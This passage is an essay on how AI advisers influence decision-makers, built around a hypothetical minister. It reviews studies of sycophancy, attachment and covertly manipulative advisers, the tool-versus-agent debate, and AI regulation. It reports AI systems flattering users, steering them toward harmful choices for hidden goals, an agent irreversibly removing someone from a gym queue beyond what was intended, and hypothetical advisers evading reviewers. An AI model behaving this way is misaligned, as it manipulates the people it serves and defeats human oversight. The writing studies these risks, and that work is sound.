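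This process can turn a slight preference into a strong habit. Suppose the minister's flood plan relies on an outdated rainfall figure. One answer praises the plan, another corrects the figure, and raters prefer the praise 55% of the time. A preference model would typically represent this as a difference in score of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. If training fully optimises a common objective, it multiplies the odds of praise over correction by

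e^(0.2/β),

where β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. If the model used to give each answer half the time and β is 0.1, it ends up praising the plan 88% of the time. If β is 0.05, it does so 98% of the time.

The example assumes that raters slightly prefer mistaken praise. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found some early evidence of this in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They labelled pairs of answers from one of Anthropic's training datasets with 23 features, and estimated how each feature affected which answer raters chose. Other things being equal, raters were somewhat more likely to choose an answer that matched the user's beliefs and biases. They were also more likely to choose a truthful answer, so the ratings rewarded models for both agreement and truthfulness.

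*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts agreement as sycophantic only when the user's claim called for correction or qualification. A language model graded answers from three datasets of human preferences, and its verdicts matched human ones on about 92% of test examples. The table, however, shows how often the preferred answer was more agreeable than the alternative, whether or not the agreement was appropriate.

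| Dataset | More agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

When two answers differed in agreeableness, people chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. Much of this preference was for agreement with users who were right. When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, people still chose the more agreeable answer more often than the other, by 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF. In Community Alignment, they chose it slightly less often than the other.

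The difference may be due to who rated the answers. Chatbot Arena collects votes from people using the site for themselves, while HH-RLHF paid workers to imagine that they had written the requests. A minister who rates her own system's answers is more like the Chatbot Arena voters. Those voters' preference for agreeable answers was also stronger when the stakes were high. But the datasets differ in other ways, including the questions people asked.

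Developers can also use a language model to rate responses. Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked for desirable-sounding values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that might lead an automated judge to reward flattery. They then trained a small Llama model with judges whose instructions either emphasised or played down these values. Emphasising them made inappropriate agreement 2.95 percentage points more common. These values were deliberately chosen as likely to have this effect, and values picked at random sometimes increased such agreement and sometimes reduced it. Still, the result suggests that a model can become somewhat more sycophantic without any ratings from users.

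The best-known failure was an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and the update's other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

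OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly wrong, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. A trial that measures whether users like a model is unlikely to catch sycophancy, because users like flattery.

### What flattery does to users

Flattery would do less harm if people recognised and discounted it. Myra Cheng, Cinoo Lee and colleagues (2026) found little sign of this in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first compared how often 11 AI models and people endorsed what users had done. The models did so 49% more often, even in cases that involved deception or illegality. If people endorsed 40% of the actions, for example, the models would endorse about 60%.

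The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In one, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. A single conversation with a sycophantic model made participants more convinced that they were right and less willing to take responsibility or repair the relationship. They also trusted the sycophantic model more and preferred it, so their ratings would encourage developers to make the next model sycophantic too.

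Sycophancy doesn't push everyone towards the same outcome. If the minister and the finance minister disagreed about the flood budget, the same system could tell each that the other was being unreasonable. An auditor looking for a consistent bias in its advice might find none, even though both ministers had become more stubborn.

Anthropic has also looked for harmful influence in real use. It considers an interaction potentially disempowering if it makes someone less able to form accurate beliefs, make their own value judgements or act on their values. According to BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats*, the researchers analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found signs of distorted beliefs in about 1 in 1,300 and of distorted actions in about 1 in 6,000. The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"* adds that the affected users initially rated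 these conversations positively, so their ratings are again the wrong signal to train on.

### Growing attached to a model

Early ratings can also favour a model that behaves like a friend. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied how people respond to such a model. They recruited 2,028 UK adults to talk to a version of Llama 3.1 for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

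The researchers identified a pattern in the model's internal activity that made it joke, express emotion, claim personal experiences and show an interest in the user. By adding or subtracting different amounts of this pattern, they created five versions that differed in how strongly they sought a relationship with the user, from cold and formal to very warm. They also randomly assigned participants to discuss either personal or political topics, with a model that either could or could not draw on their earlier chats.

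On scales from 0 to 100, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 7.4 points more engaging and 5.4 points more likeable than the relationship-avoiding ones, but no more helpful. The difference in engagement fell from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth.

Sadness when conversations ended, a sign of attachment, instead grew over the month for everyone, and grew faster with the warmer versions. Most of the increase came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. On average, participants with a warmer version reported 6 points more sadness. Participants' sense of being understood declined, and the month of conversations had no discernible benefit for their psychological or social health.

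These results show a problem with training on first impressions. A developer who compared the versions after one session would see the 11-point lead in engagement, but not that most of it would disappear or that users would become more attached. Moderately warm versions produced the most attachment and were more appealing than very warm ones, so user feedback might prevent the most extreme behaviour without removing the risk of attachment. The typical model released in 2025 was already about 28% of the way from Llama's default manner to the warmest version.

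Reliance, the measure most relevant to advice, included wanting to discuss problems with the model between sessions and acting on its suggestions. Warmth raised reliance by 2.7 points, while discussing personal rather than political topics raised it by 8.6. So a minister who asks her system only about dams and budgets is probably less likely to come to rely on it than one who confides in it. But acting on advice can be sensible, and these figures don't measure whether attached users were more willing to follow bad advice.

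### Advice with a hidden aim

Unlike a flatterer, a biased adviser can move someone towards an option they didn't initially favour. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested an extreme case with 233 people in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*. Participants considered either three hypothetical purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or three emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful purchases included a likely scam and a cheap product with subscription fees that would eventually exceed the buyer's budget.

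Participants rated the options, discussed them with a version of GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and then rated them again. A neutral version was told to serve the user's interests. A manipulative version was given a hidden target among the harmful options and was promised 100 points for getting the user to choose it, 50 for another harmful option and none for the good one. A second manipulative version was also given a list of psychological tactics.

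Participants switched to a harmful option in 42.3% of the emotional cases with the manipulative version, compared with 12.8% with the neutral version. For purchases, the rate was about 62% with the manipulative version. Sabour and colleagues give two figures for the neutral version, 28.3% and 35.8%, both much lower. The list of tactics did not significantly change how often participants switched. Most participants described even the manipulative versions as helpful.

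A rule against false statements would probably have prevented only part of this. Sabour and colleagues classified the tactics used by the version that had the list, and found fabricated information in only 3.9% of its responses about purchases and 1.9% of those about emotional problems. That version more often tried to make the user feel good or divert their attention. A broader duty of honesty should rule out the hidden aim, but an auditor would have to detect that aim from a conversation that most users found helpful.

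Participants made a fair number of harmful choices even after using the neutral version. Sabour and colleagues suggest that biases in the underlying model may have contributed, although people can also change their minds for other reasons. The scenarios were hypothetical, so participants risked no money or friendships.

### When experts adopt an honest adviser's preferences

Many professional decisions have several defensible answers, and even an honest adviser may favour one. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), people commonly assume that experts can hand work to an AI agent and still make the important decisions themselves. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* (2026) with 50 people who analyse cause and effect professionally. Each used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to estimate how much an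 advisory programme helped farms in a fictional cooperative, and then recommended whether to expand or end the programme.

Turner's *AI advice and expert judgment* (2026) lists the four choices in the analysis, each with two defensible options. Participants chose, for example, whether to measure crop yield per hectare or relative to operating costs, and whether to weight farms equally or by production. Without participants' knowledge, a coin flip determined which option the agent favoured for each choice and for the final recommendation. According to the German news site KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent had hidden instructions to stay honest, leave the data unaltered and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

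On the four analytical choices, participants chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Some of this could be indifference, since someone with no preference loses little by taking the agent's suggestion. But Wright (2026), in *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds*, reports that participants who had already taken a side switched in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed.

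The agent's preference about the final recommendation had a smaller effect, 17 percentage points, which could be due to chance. But in an exploratory analysis, its preferences on the four earlier choices alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. The agent therefore seems to have influenced the recommendation mainly through the analysis behind it, which it could do without lying.

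Participants' own accounts often didn't reveal this influence. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. Participants remembered most of their decisions accurately, so they hadn't just forgotten what they did. If the minister asked her officials how much they relied on her system, they could sincerely underestimate it.

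The study was small, and 17 participants had started before the researchers registered their analysis plan. Participants had no stake in the cooperative, and Wright points out that experienced farmers might have been less willing to follow the agent. Since both options were defensible, following the agent wasn't necessarily a mistake. The danger is greater when many people use the same system. If 20 ministries each chose independently between two equally popular methods, about 10 would choose each. If they all consulted a system that favoured one method, and followed it as often as these participants did, about 17 would choose that method, and their agreement would look like independent support for it.

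Tomaino found that people see little point in arguing with an AI system, which may be one reason they accept such advice. The participants in those studies discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or evening. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade than people, and many thought that it couldn't really hold an opinion or that its position was fixed.

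Restrictions might reinforce this attitude. If the minister knows her system will forget the conversation by tomorrow, she has even less reason to try to change its mind. But arguing back might still help her think of an objection she would otherwise have missed. Tomaino's participants weren't experts making professional decisions, so the studies can't show how much this tendency contributed to the 86%.

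### What different restrictions would change

Removing the system's tools would probably make little difference to flattery or attachment, because both need only conversation. Sabour's manipulative advisers also used only text. The agent in the expert study could write and run code, and the experiment did not include a version that couldn't. Analysts who had to write the code themselves might notice more of the choices involved, but they could still ask the system which option to take.

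The evidence on memory is mixed. Access to earlier chats had no detectable effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful Kirk's participants found the model. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that the company had no evidence of a general increase. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this more directly by giving 14 models 3,298 messages from invented users, designed to elicit inappropriate agreement. An earlier conversation that revealed a user's personality made such agreement more common, even when the conversation came from a different user. A long analytical text made it slightly less common, so the effect didn't come from length alone.

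Personal data had the largest effect in that experiment. A matching profile of the user, placed directly before the message, raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. Withholding the minister's file from her system should reduce flattery somewhat, even though personal details added little to deliberate persuasion in the experiments described earlier. But the system would still learn about her as she talked. It is also unclear how much manipulation depends on such data, because Sabour and colleagues gave all versions of their adviser the participants' personality traits. In the expert study, coin flips set the agent's preferences, so they didn't depend on the participant.

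Training without users' ratings, as in the Scientist AI proposal, would remove one source of sycophancy, and perhaps of excessive warmth. The withdrawal of the GPT-4o update suggests this would help, but the update combined several changes, so the effect of user ratings is hard to isolate. Paid raters and automated judges can also reward agreement. Kirk and colleagues adjusted warmth directly instead of training on ratings, so their experiment doesn't show how much warmth comes from user feedback.

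None of these restrictions would necessarily remove a model's preference for one defensible method over another. A model might favour a method because it appeared more often in the training text. Turner suggests instructing an AI assistant to point out each judgement call and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. This would make the minister's options clearer, but the system would still select which judgement calls to mention and how to describe the alternatives.

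## Whether restriction is enough: the arguments compared

Suppose the minister asks her system how to treat a fatal nerve disease that affects 2,000 people in her country. It recommends a trial of a new compound and gives 40 pages of reasons, but her pharmacologists can follow only the first ten. The system can't order the compound or enrol a patient, so the trial can't start unless she approves it. If she does, doctors will give patients a drug that nobody in the ministry can evaluate.

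Researchers disagree about how much the restriction protects those patients. Some think it is enough if it removes the system's goals as well as its ability to act. Others think the system also needs good motives. More pessimistic researchers expect restriction to fail, because people carry out what a useful system recommends. Some doubt that words alone are very dangerous, because people resist advice and check it against other sources.

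### Removing goals as well as actions

Bengio and his colleagues at LawZero argue that a predictor can be safe if its training gives it no stake in the effects of its answers. Such a predictor might estimate a 35% chance that the compound slows the disease, and it would have no incentive to report 60% to get the trial approved. But *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* doesn't claim that this estimate is right, since an honest predictor can still be wrong if it has too little data.

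In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) instead limits the scope of each system's task. He expects advanced AI to consist of many services, each developed for a bounded job such as translating a document or designing a component. A service can search and plan as intensively as its job requires, but nobody gives it a goal for the world as a whole.

Medical research is one of Drexler's test cases. Other researchers had worried that a single powerful agent told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people to experiment on. Drexler replies that nobody needs to give one system the whole job. In the minister's case, one service could propose compounds, another could predict their side effects, and a third could look for flaws in the trial plan. People would still decide what to fund and whether to test a compound on patients, as the law already requires.

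Drexler also explains how to avoid training an adviser to be pushy. A system rewarded for results maximises a × V, where a is the chance that the ministry accepts a recommendation and V is the value of the result if it does. The system can therefore gain by making its advice either better or harder to refuse. Suppose a compound has a 40% chance of working. If an honest description persuades the ministry half the time, the chance of a successful trial is 20%. If an exaggerated description persuades it 90% of the time, the chance is 36%. Drexler would reward the system for V alone, which is 40% in both cases, so it would gain nothing by exaggerating.

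This works only if developers can estimate V without relying on which recommendations people accept. Suppose the system recommends one compound for each of 100 diseases. Half of the compounds have a 60% chance of success, and the other half have a 20% chance. If the ministry tests them all, 40% of the trials succeed. If the system describes the less promising compounds so gloomily that the ministry tests only the others, 60% succeed. A developer who scored the system on the average result of accepted advice would reward it for this, although none of its recommendations had improved.

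Drexler doesn't expect developers to follow his rule automatically. He warns that if they compete for users, the most popular systems may be the ones with the most seductive advice. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* adds that anyone who can build well-behaved systems out of such services could probably build dangerous agents by the same methods. It also quotes a later post in which Drexler says that the importance of concerns about agents is "assumed, not debated". He therefore argues that people can get the benefits of very capable AI without building a general agent, not that nobody will build one.

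### Adding good motives

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom treat restriction as one layer of protection among several. In *Thinking Inside the Box*, they start from the danger of a very capable system with flawed motives, and note that a motive chosen at random would leave out most of what people care about. Confinement limits the damage such a system can do and gives people more chances to examine and adjust it, but doesn't correct its motives.

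This view faces a difficulty described on LessWrong. An oracle with its own goals affects the world through its answers, so according to one argument it is safe only if those goals are fully compatible with human ones. But anyone who could specify such goals could give them to an unrestricted system and wouldn't need an oracle.

That argument relies too heavily on the oracle's motives. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 compounds the system proposes would seriously harm patients, and the ministry's reviewers reject 90% of the harmful ones and 10% of the rest. They pass 10 harmful compounds and 810 harmless ones, so the harmful share falls from 10% to 1.2%. Restriction makes this review possible, and the review works well as long as the harmful proposals are honest mistakes.

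Now suppose the system has a reason to get harmful compounds approved and can predict what the reviewers will notice. Every harmful compound it proposes looks harmless, so all 100 pass. The harmful share is then 11%, slightly higher than with no review.

So the system's motives matter, but they needn't include everything that people value. The review only requires that the system not look for the reviewers' blind spots. The honesty tests described earlier can't establish this, though, because a system that could predict its reviewers might also recognise a test.

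### The exchange over tool AI

The case against restriction owes much to a 2012 argument. In *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, claimed that the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that worked on making advanced AI safe, had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent.

His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The driver can follow it, change the settings or ignore it, and the program has no reason to trick her. Karnofsky described the two kinds of system as a pair of instructions each:

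- A tool works out which action would do best by some measure, then summarises the calculation for the user.
- An agent works out which action would do best by the same measure, then carries it out.

He argued that programmers can nearly always separate calculation from execution, and so can leave execution out. He also distinguished tools from oracles. People at the time usually imagined an oracle as an agent locked in a box, whereas a tool would have no wishes to contain. In the minister's case, a tool would list compounds with their scores, likely side effects and alternatives, and she could ask for a new list that gave more weight to safety.

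Karnofsky expected people to object that somebody would build an agent anyway, to gain power over rivals. He replied that such a person would be ignoring ordinary caution and would be unlikely to slow down for a theory of safe AI. In his view, the remedy would be security measures to stop people from launching dangerous agents.

Yudkowsky, who worked at the institute, replied that this description left out two difficulties. Even Google Maps doesn't check every route, and a very capable planner couldn't examine every plan, so its recommendation would depend on how it searched as well as on what the user wanted. It would also need a way to explain plans that people couldn't follow. The full reason for a chess computer's move is a tree of billions of continuations. A summary short enough to read omits almost all of it, so designers have to specify what makes a summary good.

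Designers could reward the system for giving users accurate expectations or for producing good outcomes, but both of these obvious specifications can go wrong. Yudkowsky borrowed an example of the first from a reader. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the system answers that he will certainly die soon. He despairs and ends his life, which makes the forecast accurate and gets rid of the disease at no cost. Under the second specification, the system may tell users something false that leads them to act well. *Tools versus agents* makes a similar point, that the criteria for a good summary play the same role as the goal in an agent. Spot checks help, but they are weak security against a system that is good at meeting those criteria.

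Karnofsky and Yudkowsky were each right about part of the problem. Karnofsky showed that a program can calculate a plan without executing it, and that planning doesn't require a wish to see the plan carried out. But as Yudkowsky showed, leaving out the execution doesn't determine what the user will read. Google Maps avoids this difficulty because a driver can understand a route at a glance and will soon find out if it is bad.

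A commenter under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, the full version of Karnofsky's critique, argued that the danger lies in how people use the system. Driving directions are probably safe, but people could follow a long and complicated plan without understanding its purpose, and bring about something they never intended. Yet most of the benefit of a very capable system, the commenter added, would come from such plans. The minister's 40 pages are a small example, because if she asks for a plan her staff can fully understand, she loses the compound they couldn't have found.

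### Why tools turn into agents

Another commenter in that discussion, a system administrator, described how this happens in ordinary work. He writes a program that answers a question, and once it does so reliably, he lets it act with as little human input as possible. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern argues more generally that agents will displace tools because they are more profitable and more intelligent.

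The economic part starts from what people want. A traveller wants to reach her destination, and directions are only a means to that. A person who approves each step also slows the process. If approvals take half the time, even an infinitely fast machine can only double the overall speed. Eventually the person may also make the results worse. In the computer-assisted chess tournaments Gwern describes, human partners contributed a great deal at first, but from around 2007 teams increasingly lost because of human errors, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

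The argument about intelligence is that a system learns better if it can choose what to look at, which experiment to run next and how long to think. For example, a medical trial that is adjusted as results come in can often finish with far fewer patients than a fixed design needs. An agent can also choose to only answer questions, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool, given enough training data.

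Even without competition, an honest tool might recommend lifting the restriction. *Tools want to become agents* points out that when someone asks for the best plan within her resources, those resources include the AI system itself. The minister's system could truthfully tell her that more patients would benefit if it adjusted their doses every day without waiting for a doctor's approval. She would then have to weigh a clear medical benefit against a danger that might never occur.

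By late 2026, events had largely confirmed the economic part. Lu and Bengio describe a shift from chatbots that answer one question at a time to agents that receive a goal and decide how to reach it. According to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, AI companies are pursuing this shift because it makes business sense and their users want it. Lu and Bengio give the example of an Australian who asked an agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, and removed the person at the front of the queue. The man immediately asked it to undo this, but it couldn't. A tool would have reported the flaw and left him to decide whether to exploit it.

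The evidence on intelligence is more mixed. Language models acquired much of their general knowledge by predicting fixed collections of text, without acting on anything, which is closer to what Karnofsky expected. Developers have since made them much better at long tasks by letting them try things and learn from the results. Lu and Bengio combine the two approaches by making the restricted system, a predictor without goals, one component of an agent. The agent does the planning, and the predictor judges whether its proposed actions are safe.

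The pressure also varies with the kind of decision. Drexler expects people to hand over fast decisions, such as those in missile defence or financial trading, but to keep strategic ones, because a system that could make an excellent strategic decision could also suggest several excellent options. The drug trial fits this pattern. If the review takes two months and the trial five years, abolishing the review would save only about 3% of the time. But if the system proposed 1,000 compounds a week, the reviewers would become the bottleneck, and the ministry would be tempted to replace them.

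People can act on a system's behalf without formally giving it any power. Gwern notes that the more users trust a tool, the less they check its answers before following them. If a minister has approved 200 of a system's drug recommendations in a row, she may sign the next one without checking it, and patients will receive the drug just as if the system had ordered it.

A system that people obey still differs from one that pursues a goal. Suppose the minister announces that she will reject any compound with a risk of liver damage above 5%. A system trying to get its compound tested might now report a risk of 4%, while a predictor with no stake in the trial would give the same estimate as before. The minister's obedience makes the predictor's mistakes more harmful, but it doesn't give the predictor a reason to exploit her trust.

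### Whether people resist, check and compare

People who consider communication a limited danger can point to the weak effects of AI persuasion outside the laboratory, especially in elections. But the minister asked for a treatment and wants one to exist, so she has little reason to resist the recommendation.

She could compare it with other sources, for example by asking two more AI systems. If each system wrongly endorses a harmful compound 10% of the time, and their errors are independent, all three will do so 0.1% of the time. But they have probably learned from the same medical literature. If a flawed but influential study misleads all of them in 5% of cases, they will agree on a harmful compound at least 5% of the time, 50 times as often. So their agreement would reassure her far more than it should.

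Checking is more promising, because researchers can test a drug that nobody fully understands. They can give small doses to a few volunteers, compare patients who do and don't receive the drug, and stop if too many fall ill. They need to understand the results, but not the system's last 30 pages. A trial therefore gives the ministry protection it wouldn't have if it believed the recommendation and prescribed the drug to everyone.

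How much protection a trial gives depends on how many people will take the drug. Suppose 300 patients receive the compound and none suffers serious harm. By the same calculation as for the honesty tests, the true rate of harm is probably below 1%, which would mean fewer than 20 cases among the country's 2,000 patients. Many of them might accept that risk because their disease is fatal. But if the system had recommended a preventive drug for 20 million healthy people, a rate just under 1% would mean almost 200,000 cases. The trial would also miss any harm that appeared after it ended.

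### When useful answers are hard to check

Under each of these approaches, somebody still has to judge either the recommendation or the system that made it. With LawZero's predictor, the ministry still has to find honest mistakes. If the ministry relies on the system's motives, it needs evidence about them, and if it relies on a summary, it has to know what the summary leaves out. Since the system can do nothing without her approval, the patients' safety depends largely on how well she and her staff make these judgements.

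Answers to harder questions tend to be harder to check. The minister could ask which of two approved drugs did better in published trials. A pharmacist could check the answer in an afternoon, but could have found it just as quickly without the system. If she asks whether an existing drug might work against the nerve disease, specialists can follow the reasoning, and the drug's side effects are already known. For a new compound, they have to depend on the trial. And if she asks how to halve the rate of dementia over 30 years, she will have left office long before anyone knows whether the advice was good. At each step, the system offers her more because her staff know less, which also makes them less able to check its answers.

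Some useful answers are nevertheless easy to check. Yudkowsky mentions that mathematicians and programmers took about 30 years to find a method that solves any Rubik's Cube in at most 20 moves. Anyone can check a particular solution by turning the cube, but checking that no shorter one exists is much harder. Similarly, for the minister's question, a trial can show that the compound works, but not that the system chose the best compound or didn't pass over a cheaper one.

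New tools can also make answers easier to check. In 2012, Yudkowsky gave a DNA sequence whose protein would fold into a cure for cancer as an example of an answer that people would have to take on faith. Software can now predict the shapes of many proteins, and scientists can compare its predictions with laboratory measurements. Drexler's proposal to use AI systems as critics could make answers in other subjects easier to check, as long as the critics don't share the adviser's errors.

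So an official could limit the system to recommendations that somebody can test without too much time or expense. This would allow the trial and rule out the 30-year dementia plan, or at least require the ministry to break it into stages that each produce results. She would give up some of the system's most valuable advice, and a rival government that accepted such advice might do better. Restricting the questions therefore creates the same kind of competitive pressure that Gwern describes for restricting actions.

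### How companies and lawmakers treat influence

Companies and lawmakers disagree about whether influence belongs among the most serious risks of AI. OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks from new models, tracked persuasion as one of four categories. The April 2025 version dropped persuasion and kept biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI systems that improve themselves. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

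Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The framework sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A model reaches the harmful manipulation threshold if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and so cause harm on a severe scale.

The two policies reflect different judgements about what kind of harm influence causes. OpenAI's tracked categories are for sudden or irreversible harms that could kill thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Influence usually works gradually and through many people's decisions, so it is easy to leave out of such a list. Google DeepMind's threshold also requires severe harm, but this can include harm that builds up over a series of conversations.

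Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques under certain conditions. The technique must have the aim or effect of seriously impairing people's ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Companies that break these rules face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

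The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, applies earlier in a model's life. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to assess their most capable models for four kinds of large-scale risk, including harmful manipulation. The code is voluntary, but following it is a recognised way to show compliance with the Act. Its description of manipulation includes attempts to influence high-stakes decision-makers as well as large populations, so it could cover a system that someone had secretly instructed to influence the minister.

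A ban on certain techniques may miss much of a system's influence, because in the policy conversations described in the first section, using more manipulative techniques didn't clearly change people's beliefs more. Google DeepMind's threshold has the advantage of depending on how far a model can change beliefs and behaviour, though someone still has to decide which changes are harmful.

None of these rules on manipulation would apply to the drug recommendation if the system made it honestly, because it involves no deceptive technique and nobody is misusing the system. If the minister trusted 30 pages that her staff couldn't follow and the compound was harmful, patients would have to rely on the ordinary rules for medical trials, which require researchers to test the drug in stages and report what happens to patients, whoever or whatever proposed it. Few of the minister's other questions come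 with comparable checks. If she asks how to reform pensions or whether to guarantee a bank's deposits, no law requires her to test the answer on a small scale before acting on it.
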